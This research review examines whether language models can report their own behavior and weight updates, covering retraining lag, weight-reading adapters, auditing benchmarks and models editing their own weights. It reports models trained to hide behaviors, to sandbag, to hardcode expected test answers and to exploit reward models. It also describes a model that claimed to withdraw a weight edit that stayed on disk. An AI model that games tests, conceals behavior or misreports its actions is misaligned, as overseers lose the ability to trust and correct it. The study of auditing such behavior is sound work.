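*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that when retraining follows the same equation as the example, two rounds are enough to find the fixed point. The records 60, 54 and 51.6 give k = (51.6 − 54)/(54 − 60) = 0.4 and s = 54 − 0.4 × 60 = 30, which gives a fixed point of 50. A developer could put 50 into the record and train the original model on that, and the report would be right after one round. This depends on s and k staying the same.

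### The lag when learning continues

In a system that keeps learning, s changes too. Suppose the model in the example has settled at 50, and other learning then adds 3 points to s every round. In the first round the model reports 50 and does 33 + 0.4 × 50 = 53. In the second round it reports 53 and does 36 + 0.4 × 53 = 57.2. The error grows from 3 to 4.2 to 4.68 and approaches 5.

To see why, let d be the change in behavior per round once it is steady. Each round adds the new 3 points, plus 0.4 times the previous round's change, so

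$$d = 3 + 0.4\,d, \qquad d = \frac{3}{1 - 0.4} = 5$$

The report describes the model's behavior from one round earlier, so it stays 5 points behind while the drift continues, and more rounds of the same training do not close the gap. The lag exceeds the 3 points of new learning because part of each round's change carries over into the next round through the record. Without this feedback (k = 0), the lag would be exactly 3 points.

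If the drift were this regular, an overseer could add 5 to every report, but working out that correction from the records is harder. Hardt notes that when s changes, the ratio of successive changes no longer gives k. The records 50, 53 and 57.2 give a ratio of 4.2/3 = 1.4, which would suggest that the changes in behavior will keep growing, although k is still 0.4.

The correlations in Blandfort and Pawar's table would not show this kind of lag. If every category followed the rule 30 + 0.4b, the new rates would be a linear function of the old ones, so both correlations would be 1 even where a report of 60 was 6 points off. The movement column is more informative, because it shows that repeating the old record exactly would give an error of about 4 or 5 points for DeepSeek and Gemma, 12 for Qwen and 27 for Llama.

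### When reports keep up with behavior

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found in *Introspective Coupling* that training a model on an old record of its behavior can teach it to describe what it does now instead of repeating the record. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as "Hint: A", and recorded how its answer changed when they removed the hint. They then trained the model to predict these effects, using only the original model's record, with a penalty for changing its ordinary answers.

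The answers shifted somewhat despite the penalty. When the old and new behavior called for different predictions, the model's prediction matched the new behavior 79 percent of the time. The figure was 82 percent in tests of moral judgments and 63 percent in tests of refusals. When Guo and colleagues left out the penalty, the model's behavior changed more and its predictions fit the old record better.

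They also copied activations from one question to another and measured how this changed the answer and the prediction about it. The two effects correlated at .89 in the model trained with the penalty, .53 in the one trained without it and .20 in the original model. The model trained with the penalty therefore seems to use much of the same computation to answer and to predict its answer, so changing one also tends to change the other. If reports in the drifting example moved four-fifths of the way from the old rate to the new one, they would lag by 1 point instead of 5.

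This explanation fits Llama's result poorly, because the penalty worked by keeping behavior close to the record, while Llama's behavior moved furthest of the four. However, when Guo and colleagues raised the learning rate, their model's behavior moved further and the preference for its new behavior grew, although its predictions became less accurate overall. They have no explanation for this. They also found no such preference with LoRA adapters of rank 80 or below, so a developer who uses small adapters may get reports that still match the old record.

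In their most relevant experiment for continual learning, the model practiced predicting the effect of hints on ordinary questions while also learning answers to nonsense questions about invented science. It never saw example predictions about the nonsense questions, yet it correctly predicted its own behavior on them 90.5 percent of the time, and 79.8 percent of the time on new nonsense questions. A system might therefore be able to report on newly learned behavior without a new record for every update. But the prediction practice ran alongside the new learning, so the experiment does not show how long the skill would last if the practice stopped.

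### One reply and a general tendency

Training a model on records of its own behavior is useful mainly if it improves the model's reports about behavior that nobody has measured. Whoever built the records has already measured the behavior in them and has little need to ask the model about it.

Blandfort and Pawar found that training a model on records of its own behavior improved its self-predictions only within narrow limits. In one experiment, they used Binder and colleagues' method to train models on 30,000 examples of predicting a property of their next reply, such as its second word. They then tested the models on new examples of that task and on predicting their general tendencies in evaluations.

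| Model | Predicting one reply | Tendencies, from a description | Tendencies, with the exact questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 45.8% → 73.6% | +0.18 → +0.19 | +0.45 → +0.50 |
| Qwen3-30B | 34.2% → 70.2% | +0.13 → +0.20 | +0.23 → +0.24 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 52.9% → 64.7% | +0.03 → −0.03 | +0.20 → +0.14 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.2% → 71.4% | +0.02 → +0.04 | +0.40 → +0.33 |

The models became much better at predicting single replies but hardly better, if at all, at describing how they tend to behave. An overseer therefore can't take success at predicting replies as evidence that a model can describe its tendencies. For example, a model might correctly predict its next word and still be unable to estimate how often it gives in to users.

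Training on rates had the reverse pattern. It brought some gains in describing tendencies, but these gains did not spread far. They were clearest on the discrimination evaluation, where Gemma's correlation rose by .408. Not all of this was self-knowledge, because the training also made Gemma's behavior more typical, so the average of other models predicted it better by .119. Subtracting the corresponding increase for each model leaves .289 for Gemma, .135 for DeepSeek, .092 for Llama and .065 for Qwen. The Llama and Qwen figures deserve little weight, since Blandfort and Pawar elsewhere exclude these models' discrimination results as too noisy to score. On sycophancy, the same training made Gemma's self-reports worse and DeepSeek's better.

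The researchers also trained models only on how each differs from a typical model. Gemma's gain on the discrimination evaluation grew to .403 after the same subtraction, but DeepSeek's disappeared.

Blandfort and Pawar conclude that training at one level of abstraction improves self-prediction only at that level. The evidence is strong that training on single replies doesn't improve predictions of tendencies, since it failed to do so in four models. The evidence is more mixed in the other direction. After training on rates, Gemma's predictions from the exact questions improved from +0.20 to +0.48 on average. Blandfort and Pawar attribute this to one evaluation, but in their figures Gemma improved on all four evaluations they scored. The other three models got slightly worse, so Gemma may be an exception. Its behavior may also have become easier to predict.

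Skills can transfer between tasks at the same level. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports that models trained to predict how edits to a prompt would change their answers also improved on questions with planted hints, which the training had not included. Both tasks concern the model's answer to a single prompt.

### Why tendencies may be harder to report

Blandfort and Pawar offer a hypothesis, which they label as interpretation. When a model reads a prompt, the activations of that forward pass already contain information about the reply it would give, so training only has to connect this information to the words of a report. But a tendency across many situations, such as giving in to 30 percent of users, follows from how the weights handle all those situations, and no single forward pass represents it. On this hypothesis, training a model to report such a tendency can only add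 a stored fact that links a kind of question to a rate.

If this is right, a trained report of a tendency would go out of date like any other stored fact, which would explain the lag in the example. A prediction of the next reply, however, could change with the weights. Tang and colleagues found that fine-tuned models learned to report a stand-in for their internal state, which makes this explanation more plausible.

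The hypothesis does not easily explain some of the evidence. A list of stored rates could not have produced correlations as high as .949 on 40 categories left out of training, so the models must have learned something more general. That could still be a rule for guessing the gap from the wording of the questions, which another model might learn equally well from the same records.

Some tendencies may also be present in every forward pass, since a single fixed vector was enough to give models a tendency they could describe. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* suggests that the ability to describe such a tendency may share a mechanism with the detection of injected concepts. The hypothesis fits a rate that depends on many details of each situation better than it fits a broad taste for risk.

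Blandfort and Pawar propose four tests, none of which they ran:

1. Show the model all the questions at once and ask for the overall rate, then compare this with asking about each question separately and averaging. If combining many cases is the obstacle, the first method should do worse.
2. Make the model write its answer to a question before it predicts its behavior. An improvement would mean that it can simulate itself but doesn't do so unprompted.
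3. Test models trained on rates and models trained on single replies at both tasks. The hypothesis predicts almost no transfer in either direction.
4. Train a linear probe to predict a model's rates from its activations while it answers.

The probe is the most direct test. If it succeeded, the activations would contain the information and the model would only be failing to report it, so better training might help. A failure would favor the hypothesis, though a simple probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form.

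## Models trained to read weight updates

A model can learn from records of its own behavior only after someone has measured that behavior. A weight reader is meant to avoid this step by working from the weight update itself. Researchers change many copies of one model, train a reader to describe each change, and test it on changes it has not seen. They can grade the descriptions because they chose the changes.

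In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) frame the task as taking a model M, a fine-tuned version M′ and a question about how they differ, and answering the question in words.

### One adapter for many altered models

Their method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, trains a single adapter to work with thousands of altered models. In the main test, each altered model has a hidden favorite topic:

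1. Pick a topic, such as the NBA, and a secret three-digit code.
2. Train a rank-1 LoRA adapter that makes the model refer to the topic when a message begins with the code, and answer as before when it doesn't.
3. Do this for 4,760 topics, and set 100 of the adapters aside for testing.
4. Train another adapter, A, on the remaining 4,660. With A and a topic adapter both attached, the model should respond to "What topic were you trained on?" by naming the topic.

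Step 4 minimizes the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(A) = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_{M_i \oplus A}(y_i \mid q_i)$$

where $M_i$ is the base model with the i-th topic adapter, ⊕ means attaching an adapter, $q_i$ is the question and $y_i$ is the right answer. Training adjusts only A. The question is always the same, so A can do well on all 4,660 models only if the answer depends on which topic adapter is attached.

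Another model scored the answers from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (nearly identical). On Qwen3-4B, the reader averaged 4.76 for the 100 held-out topics. Without the reader, the altered models scored 1.21 when asked the same question. When another model guessed the topic from their answers to 20 ordinary questions, its guesses scored 1.38. With the secret code in front of those questions, the guesses scored 4.73, about the same as the reader scored without the code. The reader also scored 4.58 on a kind of trigger absent from its training, an invisible character at a random place in the message.

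When Goel and colleagues trained an adapter to report the trigger code instead of the topic, it got 0 of 100 right on each of five models. They suspect that the topic is easier because the adapter only has to set off some version of the behavior. Finding the code means working out which input would satisfy a detector, which can be much harder than running the detector on a given input. An overseer could therefore learn that a model has a hidden behavior involving the NBA without learning which messages trigger it.

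The readers also did poorly on a task they weren't trained for. In a second task, each altered model had learned 100 news stories based on one headline that none of the stories stated outright. A reader trained for this task averaged 4.22 at recovering the headline. But the topic reader scored only 1.25 on headlines, and the headline reader scored 1.22 on topics, about what plain questioning achieves. A model that keeps learning from its users could easily change in a way that matches neither task.

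### More kinds of behavior

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tried to make readers more general by using larger models, more varied behavior and a second training stage. They built 682 altered models in eight categories. One model answers math questions correctly only when given a password, another always chooses the cheapest house, and another plays down fire risks. Most of their main tests used Llama 3.3 70B and a reader trained on six of the categories.

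The first stage uses essentially the same loss as Diff Interpretation Tuning, with a wider range of questions about the model's behavior. An adapter trained this way sometimes reports plausible behaviors that the model does not have. The second stage therefore teaches it to prefer accurate reports. Shenoy and colleagues attach the adapter to altered models they had held back, and another model rates its answers from 1 to 10. They then form pairs in which the preferred answer y⁺ scores at least 7 and the rejected answer y⁻ at least 2 points less. They train on these pairs with DPO, whose standard loss is

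$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_A(y^+)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+)} - \log\frac{p_A(y^-)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right]\right)$$

Here $p_A$ is the probability of an answer with the current adapter, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is its probability before this stage, β sets the strength of the preference, and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls when the accurate report gains probability relative to the inaccurate one. The second stage improved results on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of behavior.

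The hardest test was AuditBench, a set of 56 models with concerning behaviors that their makers had trained them not to admit. An AI investigator chatted with each model and made ten guesses about its behavior. When the investigator used the adapter, at least one guess was right 59 percent of the time. That rate was 53 percent with the next-best tool and 44 percent with the best of the other tools for examining a model's internals.

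Model size had the largest effect. On new behaviors from familiar categories, accuracy rose from 37.7 percent for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3 percent for one with 14 billion. Without the adapter, accuracy stayed below 10 percent at every size. Training on more categories also helped, but less on unfamiliar behavior. For Qwen3-14B readers, the rate of correct reports on AuditBench rose from 1.9 percent with one training category to 10.0 percent with five, and then leveled off.

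Shenoy and colleagues also tested a model that had been trained to exploit the biases of the system scoring its answers and had 52 related habits. Over 100 questions, the model reported 16 of these habits with the adapter and 2 without it. But it never reported the goal that connected them, which was to get high scores. An overseer relying on these reports might correct the habits one at a time and leave their common cause in place.

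The adapters seem to let the models report information they already have. A single trained vector, added at one layer of Qwen3-14B, more than doubled the rate of correct reports. In a model trained to add safety warnings to everything, words related to hazards and protective gear appeared in the middle layers even without the adapter, but faded before the last layers. With the adapter, they lasted long enough to reach the output. This resembles the gates that stop Gemma from reporting injected concepts. Shenoy and colleagues do not claim that the adapters produce introspection in Binder and colleagues' sense.

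### A question without a hint

The question "What topic were you trained on?" hints to the model that there is a topic. In *Imprint Reader*, Chen, Lin and Shao (2026) remove such hints by requiring the question to be statistically independent of what the model learned. An example is a request to summarize the latest change in the model's knowledge.

Their Imprint Reader starts as a complete copy of Qwen3-14B, and training can change all its weights. To prepare an update, they train another copy of Qwen3-14B on examples of one fact or one behavioral tendency, k, and keep only the weight change $\Delta\theta_k$. They add this frozen change to the Reader's weights $\theta_R$, ask a question m, and adjust $\theta_R$ to reduce

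$$-\log p(k \mid m,\ \theta_R + \Delta\theta_k)$$

They then remove the update and mount the next one. Each batch of 64 updates has 24 that carry facts, 24 that carry behavior, 8 that are empty and 8 that are random noise. For the empty and random updates, the right answer is that there is nothing to report.

Chen and colleagues tested the Reader on 100 facts and 100 behaviors from outside its training, and drew 100 answers for each. At least one answer was right for 2 percent of the facts and 16 percent of the behaviors. The researchers had discarded updates that did not produce the intended knowledge or behavior, so failed learning can't explain the low scores.

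The Reader did better at recognizing a description than at producing one. Chen and colleagues measured the probability it assigned to the correct description with the matching update mounted, and with an update for another item of the same type. The matching update reduced the loss by 0.1255 per token, which makes a 20-token description about 12 times as probable. Similarly, Shenoy and colleagues trained an adapter partly on yes-or-no questions, and its accuracy was above 90 percent when they asked whether a model had a particular behavior. An overseer could therefore learn more by asking about specific suspected changes than by asking an open question, provided that the real change is among them.

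### Where the reader sits

Chen and colleagues present their design as a reversal of earlier ones, because the update goes into the reader instead of an adapter going onto the altered model. For updates that simply add to the weights, both arrangements give the same result. If $\theta_0$ stands for the original weights and R for everything that training changed in the Reader, then

$$\theta_R + \Delta\theta = (\theta_0 + R) + \Delta\theta = (\theta_0 + \Delta\theta) + R$$

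The right-hand side is an altered model with a reader attached. Goel and colleagues had already noted that their method can be seen either way. So the Imprint Reader differs from the earlier methods mainly in that R can change every weight freely, the questions contain no hints, and training includes empty and random updates. In all three methods, the network that answers is partly the altered model and partly the reader, so its answers can't be clearly classified as self-reports or as reports by another system.

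The addition can make a change hard to notice because later layers receive only the sum. When the small network processes (1, 2), they receive (2, 2), not the original output (2, 3) and the update's contribution (0, −1) separately. Goel and colleagues see two weaknesses: the reader has no access to the original model, and its own adapter may interfere with the update it is supposed to describe.

Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, designed an adapter that receives the two parts separately. With an ordinary reader adapter BA, a layer outputs $W_0x + \Delta W x + BAx$. In their version, it outputs

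$$h = W_0x + B\,\big[A_1 N(W_0x)\,;\ A_2 N(\Delta W x)\big]$$

where N rescales a vector and the brackets join two vectors into one. In the small network, the adapter would receive rescaled versions of (2, 3) and (0, −1). The update can now reach later layers only through B, so the network processes the change as information and no longer simply acts on it.

The reader was tested on 213 adapters that people had published on Hugging Face. It had to report whether each one had made a model safer, riskier or neither in areas such as fraud and cyberattacks. This test is closer to real use than detecting a hidden interest in the NBA, because a developer who fine-tunes a model for another purpose may weaken its safety by accident.

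| Method | New models, familiar areas | Familiar models, new areas | New models, new areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| asking the altered model | 12.9 | 14.6 | 14.9 |
| always giving the most common answer | 39.5 | 30.4 | 33.7 |
| probe on the model's activations | 48.5 | 54.1 | 36.8 |
| ordinary reader adapter | 51.9 | 49.4 | 35.3 |
| adapter that receives the update separately | 52.1 | 52.3 | 41.3 |

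Each score averages accuracy with a measure that gives rare and common answers equal weight. Separating the update helped, most clearly when both the model and the area were new. But the simple probe scored nearly as well, and highest in one column, so a reader's main advantage is that it can also write a report. The design needs $\Delta W$ as a separate object. An overseer with the checkpoints from before and after training could calculate it even if training changed every weight, but Yoshida and colleagues tested only add-on adapters.

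A reader could also treat the weights as data without running them. *W2T* (2026) shows that a classifier can use an adapter's weights to predict features of the adapter's training data, such as which emotions the examples expressed, or how well the adapter will do on a test. However, the classifier can output only answers listed in advance.

Recovering sentences from the weights in this way is much harder. Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026), in *From LoRA to Language*, turned instruction documents into adapters and tried to recover the text. When they used a network to convert an adapter's numbers into a prompt for a writing model, they recovered about one bit of information from a 1,000-token document. When they instead ran the adapter inside its base model and trained a small writer on top, they recovered about 5,000 bits, including 39 to 44 percent of the key instructions. They argue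 that this is because an update affects the output only through products such as ΔWx. Running the adapter computes these products directly, whereas a network given only the numbers has to learn to simulate the base model.

The writer's best results came from adapters that had stored the document's text during training. When Swadha and colleagues trained adapters only on answers that a document had influenced, the same writers recovered 1 to 2 percent of the instructions. A writer trained on 45 of these answer-only adapters reached about 7 percent. A model that learns from use is trained in a similar way, mostly on examples of good and bad answers rather than on a written statement of what they have in common.

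They had more success with an AI agent that ran the original and altered models side by side. They trained two adapters to play a text-based household game, each with one pointless habit, such as checking the inventory just before the winning move. In 10 of 12 sessions, the agent correctly identified the habit in the instructions it wrote. A similar agent failed to find Goel and colleagues' hidden topics, even with 100 questions, because the topics appeared only after the secret code. A trained reader therefore seems most useful for behavior that ordinary use doesn't reveal.

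### Why the success rates can't be compared

The results range from 2 percent to nearly perfect, but they come from very different tests.

| Test | What the reader is asked | Answers allowed | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues, hidden topics | which topic it was trained on | 1 | similarity from 1 to 5 | 4.76 |
| Shenoy and colleagues, familiar categories, 14B model | general questions about its behavior | each answer counts | same type of behavior | 77.3% |
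| Shenoy and colleagues, AuditBench, 14B model | the same | each answer counts | same type of behavior | 10.0% |
| Shenoy and colleagues, AuditBench, 70B model | an investigation by an AI agent | 10 guesses | any guess is right | 59% |
| Chen and colleagues, behavior | a question with no hint | 100 | a complete description | 16% |
| Chen and colleagues, facts | a question with no hint | 100 | a complete statement | 2% |

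In the first test, the reader has been trained to answer with a topic, while the Imprint Reader may have to identify one scientific fact among all possible facts. The judges also differ in strictness. Shenoy and colleagues' grading instructions count "I have issues with response length" as a match for a habit of writing overly long answers. Chen and colleagues' judge rejects a statement that lacks its subject or a necessary qualification.

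Allowing 100 answers makes the last two results look better than they are. If 16 of 100 updates had at least one correct answer, the success rate for a single answer could be anywhere from 0.16 percent (if each of the 16 had only one correct answer) to 16 percent (if all their answers were correct). The 59 percent also depends partly on the investigator, which could chat with the model and combine several clues.

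The same method, used with the same size of model, scored 77.3 percent on familiar categories and 10.0 percent on AuditBench, so the choice of test can matter more than the choice of reader. None of these papers tests all three readers on the same updates, and the evidence therefore does not show which is best.

### Descriptions of changes that never happened

If a system updates its weights every few hours, most updates probably contain nothing an overseer needs to act on. A model trained to read updates would then raise constant false alarms if it always found something. Shenoy and colleagues report that their adapters have a high rate of false positives. When they attached one to the unaltered base model, many of the behaviors it reported came from the adapter's training set, not the model. They give no overall rate for this case.

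They do give a rate for one type of claim. Two models from an earlier auditing exercise deliberately underperform on tests, and with the adapter attached, 33.0 percent of their answers described something of the kind. So did 15.8 percent of the answers from AuditBench models that do not have this behavior. Suppose that one update in 100 teaches a model to underperform deliberately, and an overseer asks one question after each update. The chance that a positive answer is correct is

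$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.330}{0.01 \times 0.330 + 0.99 \times 0.158} \approx 0.021$$

or about 2 percent. Asking 100 questions would help a great deal if every underperforming model gave positive answers at close to 33 percent and every other model at close to 16 percent. Two underperforming models are too few to establish that.

Training on harmless examples may reduce false alarms but also cause real problems to go unreported. When Shenoy and colleagues added a category of harmless personas to the training set, the average rate of correct reports on one group of AuditBench models fell from 40.5 to 25.6 percent. They suspect the adapter had learned to expect harmless behavior.

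Chen and colleagues train their Reader on empty and random updates because, they say, earlier readers produced made-up descriptions of updates that carry no information. The Reader's loss on these controls fell quickly, but the correct replies followed fairly fixed patterns and were easy to learn. They do not report how often the Reader describes a nonexistent change when it answers freely.

These controls are also easier than the cases that matter. An overseer can detect an empty update by subtracting one checkpoint from the other, and random noise probably doesn't look much like the result of training. The difficult case is a real update that did something dull, such as improving the layout of tables. Compared with no update, the matching update reduced the Reader's loss on the correct description by 0.2227 per token, and an unrelated real update reduced it by 0.0972. So about 44% of the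 reduction came from supplying a real update, regardless of its content.

False details can also accompany true ones. Even with the right adapter, 39 percent of the statements that Swadha and colleagues' writers produced had no support in the original document. For adapters trained only on behavior, about four-fifths of the prose was unsupported. With the wrong adapter, the writers recovered no more than 1.5 percent of the right document's key instructions, which shows that their text depended on the adapter. But an overseer can't use this check to decide which sentences to believe.

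### New behavior and old behavior

The most important result for continual learning comes from a small experiment by Shenoy and colleagues on two AuditBench models. One gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and the other cheats on impossible programming problems by writing in the answers that the tests expect. Neither had ever admitted its behavior when asked directly.

The researchers usually train the adapter to read changes to an ordinary base model, then apply it to a model with one of these behaviors. In this order, the adapter reported the two behaviors in 22 and 26 percent of answers. In the reverse order, the base model already has the behavior when the adapter's training begins. Every altered model in the training set is a further modification of that base, so the adapter learns to report only the modifications. When the researchers then applied it to the base model,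 it reported the two behaviors in 8 and 10 percent of answers.

The training loss may explain this. If M′ is a base model that already has the behavior, every training example has the form M′ + Δᵢ, and the right answer depends only on Δᵢ. The old behavior is present in every example but is never part of the right answer. Reporting it would be penalized, so training pushes the adapter to treat it as normal. Shenoy and colleagues were surprised that the adapter reported it at all.

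This evidence is thin. It covers only two behaviors, and the adapters went through only the first training stage. For the base model with the old behavior, that stage used just two categories of altered models. Better training could easily change the size of the gap. But one would expect some gap, because researchers train weight readers to report differences from a particular starting point, which makes it much harder for them to report anything that was already true at that point.

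For a system that keeps learning, the checkpoint a reader is trained for matters as much as the reader's accuracy. Suppose a model becomes too agreeable in June and its developer trains a new reader in July. The July reader will tend to miss the agreeableness because it is present in every model the reader trains on. A reader from May has a better chance of reporting it, if that reader still works on the July model. Developers would therefore have a reason to keep old readers and their checkpoints.

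### After many updates

After n updates, a model's weights are

$$\theta_n = \theta_0 + \delta_1 + \delta_2 + \dots + \delta_n$$

where $\theta_0$ is the version that the reader was trained for. If an overseer attaches the reader to the current model, it has to describe the whole sum. Suppose there have been 100 updates of equal size, in unrelated directions. The latest one then accounts for only 1 percent of the sum's squared length. The sum also carries no dates, so the reader could correctly report a habit without being able to tell whether the model acquired it last night or three months ago.

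Higher rank alone may not be a problem. Goel and colleagues' reader, trained only on rank-1 updates, scored 4.79 on rank-64 updates to Qwen3-4B. It scored 2.75 on updates that changed all the weights, although the equivalent reader for Gemma3-4B scored 4.58 on such updates. But each of these larger updates taught one topic, while a sum of 64 separate updates could teach 64. The model with 52 habits is better evidence for that case, and the adapter found fewer than a third of its habits.

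An overseer with saved checkpoints could subtract the second-to-last from the last and give the reader only $\delta_n$. But the reader would run this update on top of the original weights instead of the weights it was applied to, so it could describe the isolated update perfectly and still be wrong about its effect on the live model. Take a network that multiplies its input by a and then by b, so that y = b·a·x, with both weights starting at 1. The first update changes a to −1, and the second raises b to 2. For positive inputs, the second update lowers the live model's output from −x to −2x, but the same update added to the original model would raise the output from x to 2x.

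The third option is to train a new reader for every checkpoint. On one high-end processor, Goel and colleagues needed 29.1 seconds to make each altered copy of Qwen3-4B, or about 38 hours for all 4,660. A reader trained on 1,165 copies did almost as well (4.73), and making that many would take about nine and a half hours, plus the time to train the reader. For a model this small, two such processors could barely make the copies within Composer's five-hour cycle, and larger models would need much more computing. Each new reader's baseline would also include everything the model had learned earlier, so the reader would work best on the latest change and worst on everything before it.

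Shenoy and colleagues came closest to testing successive updates with nine models that they trained in two phases. The first phase used 20,000 harmless examples to teach the models a cipher. The second used 317 examples to teach them to answer harmful requests written in the cipher. With the adapter and a procedure for summarizing its answers, the researchers identified the loss of refusals in 57.8 percent of attempts, and at least once for seven of the nine models. The adapter's answers never mentioned the cipher, so they revealed a result of the second phase but not what the models had learned in the first. This does not show that older changes are harder to detect, because Shenoy and colleagues offer another explanation. The ciphers' names appeared only in users' messages, which the models did not learn to produce.

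Some of the other test models had also been through several stages of training, such as learning a behavior and then learning to deny it. But none of the papers on the three readers, nor the one by Yoshida and colleagues, tracks how a reader's accuracy changes as updates accumulate. To do that, researchers would have to train a reader once, apply a long series of known updates, and ask it after each one about the newest change and the older ones. Some updates would need to reverse earlier ones, because a reader can be out of date by reporting a habit the model has lost as well as by missing a new one.

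## A model given its own weight files

A weight reader takes in an update by running it, then describes it in words. A model with a Python session can instead open the weight files and do arithmetic on them. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave four Qwen3.5 models this access and asked each to get better at mathematics by changing its weights. These are ordinary language models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, unlike the networks that Schmidhuber and Irie built to modify themselves. The aim was self-improvement, but unless a model improves by luck, it must first find out something true about its weights.

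### What happens in a session

A session begins with the model's graded answers to 256 practice problems and a summary of how it fails. The model then takes one action per turn. It can:

- run Python code that reads or replaces tensors, the arrays of numbers that make up the files (up to 200 times)
- answer practice problems with the original weights, the edited weights or both
- read the activations that any layer produces on texts of its choice.

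The last two actions share a budget of 20 forward passes, and each pass covers a whole batch of problems or texts. The Python session blocks gradients and optimizers, so the model has to work out every new weight value itself. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025), a model wrote its own training data, but fine-tuning still changed the weights.

To test an edit, the model answers the same problems with the original and edited weights, using the same random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in sampling. This removes much of the chance variation from the comparison. In the last test of one session, the 27B model answered 39 problems three times with each set of weights. It got 14 answers right only with the edit and 4 only without it, a net gain of 10 answers in 117, or 8.5 percentage points.

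### Weakening one direction

Several of the 27B model's edits weaken one direction in a layer's output. A helper function in the Python session computes

$$W_{\text{new}} = W - \alpha\, u u^{\top} W$$

where u is a direction of length 1 and α is the share of it to remove. With the small network's original weights, u = (0.6, 0.8) and α = 0.5, this gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} - 0.5 \begin{pmatrix} 0.36 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.4 & -0.24 \\ 0.2 & 0.68 \end{pmatrix}$$

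For the input (1, 2), the old output is (2, 3), and its component along u is 0.6·2 + 0.8·3 = 3.6. The new output is (0.92, 1.56), and its component along u is 1.8, exactly half the old one. The component at right angles to u stays at 0.2. Like ΔW in the small network, the change has rank 1.

The 27B model found its direction by comparing its activations on finished and unfinished answers. In the session with the 39-problem test, 80.5 percent of its initial answers had hit the 4,096-token limit before finishing, while 96 percent of the finished ones were right. The model first edited layers 56 and 48, but its tests mostly showed harm. It then averaged its layer-8 activations over 20 answers of each kind, took the direction between the two averages, and removed 5 percent of that direction from the two matrices that write layer 8's output. On 490 unseen problems with eight answers each, accuracy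 rose from 57.2 to 58.3 percent.

### Results by size

| Model | What it did in its session | Accuracy on unseen problems |
|---|---|---|
| 2B | 90% of its code runs failed, and it never ran its own weights | no edit |
| 4B | changed up to 240 tensors, and the edited model solved nothing in any of 17 paired tests | edit withdrawn |
| 9B | added noise to its last layers and tested only on problems it already failed | 47.5% → 0% |
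| 27B, same token limit | tested an edit against its loops, which did not help on a broader set of problems | edit withdrawn |
| 27B, best later session | shifted one parameter in all 48 of its linear-attention layers | 57.2% → 63.8% |

The 2B model, which had tools for opening its own parameters, falsely described itself as "a text model without actual neural network weights" that it could edit.

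Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability to rewrite oneself emerges with scale, but their evidence is weaker than it looks. Each smaller model had only one complete session on its own weights and did not improve itself, but neither did the 27B model at the token limit that all four sizes shared. The 27B model improved only in later sessions, where shorter answers allowed more tests. A 9B model with ten attempts might also have found an improvement. Still, the smaller models' mistakes suggest that they lacked skill at experiments. The 4B model, for example, kept adding edits after repeated tests had shown that the edits broke it.

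The 27B model's last message contained a statement that it was withdrawing its edit and the code to do so. The framework did not run code in last messages during that session, so the ten edited matrices stayed on disk. Fan and colleagues counted the session as a withdrawal based on the model's statement, but an overseer who relied on that self-report would have been wrong about the files.

### Eight sessions with a check

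In a later set of sessions, the framework tested the model's edit once on 256 practice problems that the model could not read. The model saw the result and decided whether to submit. It withdrew in five of the first eight sessions. In three of those it had kept no edit, and in the other two it gave up its edit after the test. It submitted an edit in each of the remaining three sessions.

| Session | Edit | Gain in the check | Gain on 490 unseen problems |
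|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | time-step bias raised by 3.0 in 7 layers | +2.5 points | +0.5 (not significant) |
| 2 | five times a measured direction subtracted in layer 63 | +6.6 | +4.0 |
| 8 | time-step bias raised by 0.5 in all 48 linear-attention layers | +2.5 | +6.6 |

The time-step bias helps set how quickly a linear-attention layer forgets earlier text. Sessions 1 and 8 had the same result in the check, but session 1's edit did almost nothing on new problems, while session 8's was the best of all. The model had good evidence that session 8's edit was worth submitting, but no way of knowing how good it was. With α = 5, session 2's edit multiplies the component along u by 1 − 5 = −4, which reverses it and makes it four times as large rather than weakening it.

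Fan and colleagues emphasize that accuracy never falls over the eight sessions. That is partly due to the order in which the sessions happened to occur. Every session starts from the base weights, and each submitted edit replaces the previous one instead of adding to it. If session 8 had come first and session 1 second, accuracy would have fallen from 63.8 to 57.8 percent. Three different results in random order have only a one in six chance of rising every time.

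### Repairing a damaged copy

A model may fail to improve itself because it is bad at inspecting its weights, or because they contain nothing that a simple edit could fix. To distinguish between these explanations, Fan and colleagues damaged a copy of the 27B model by overwriting eight rows of one matrix in layer 30 with random noise 200 times as large as the typical spread of the matrix's values. The copy then solved no problems. The undamaged model did the repair work, told only that some values in the copy were corrupt.

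The copy's activations grew sharply with depth, and the model at first wrongly guessed that the fault lay in the earliest layers. After its first edits failed, it divided the largest weight by the median weight in most of the matrices through which layers write their output. The ratio was 1,397 in the damaged matrix and at most 162.3 in the others. The model correctly identified the damaged matrix and clipped every weight in it that exceeded 15 times the median.

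However, it also believed that the corruption was "systematic across nearly all layers", so it applied the same rule to 19 healthy matrices.

| Version of the copy | Accuracy on 200 unseen problems |
|---|---|
| undamaged | 58.5% |
| damaged | 0% |
| whole repair, 20 matrices | 33.0% |
| repair to the named matrix only | 55.0% |
| repair to the other 19 only | 0.5% |

The model's correct finding added 55 points, but its false belief about the other matrices took away 22 of them. On six sets of image problems, the repaired copy scored 70.2 percent, compared with 7.3 percent for the damaged copy and 84.3 percent for the undamaged model. The repair restored 83 percent of the original accuracy on these problems, although the model had tested it only on text.

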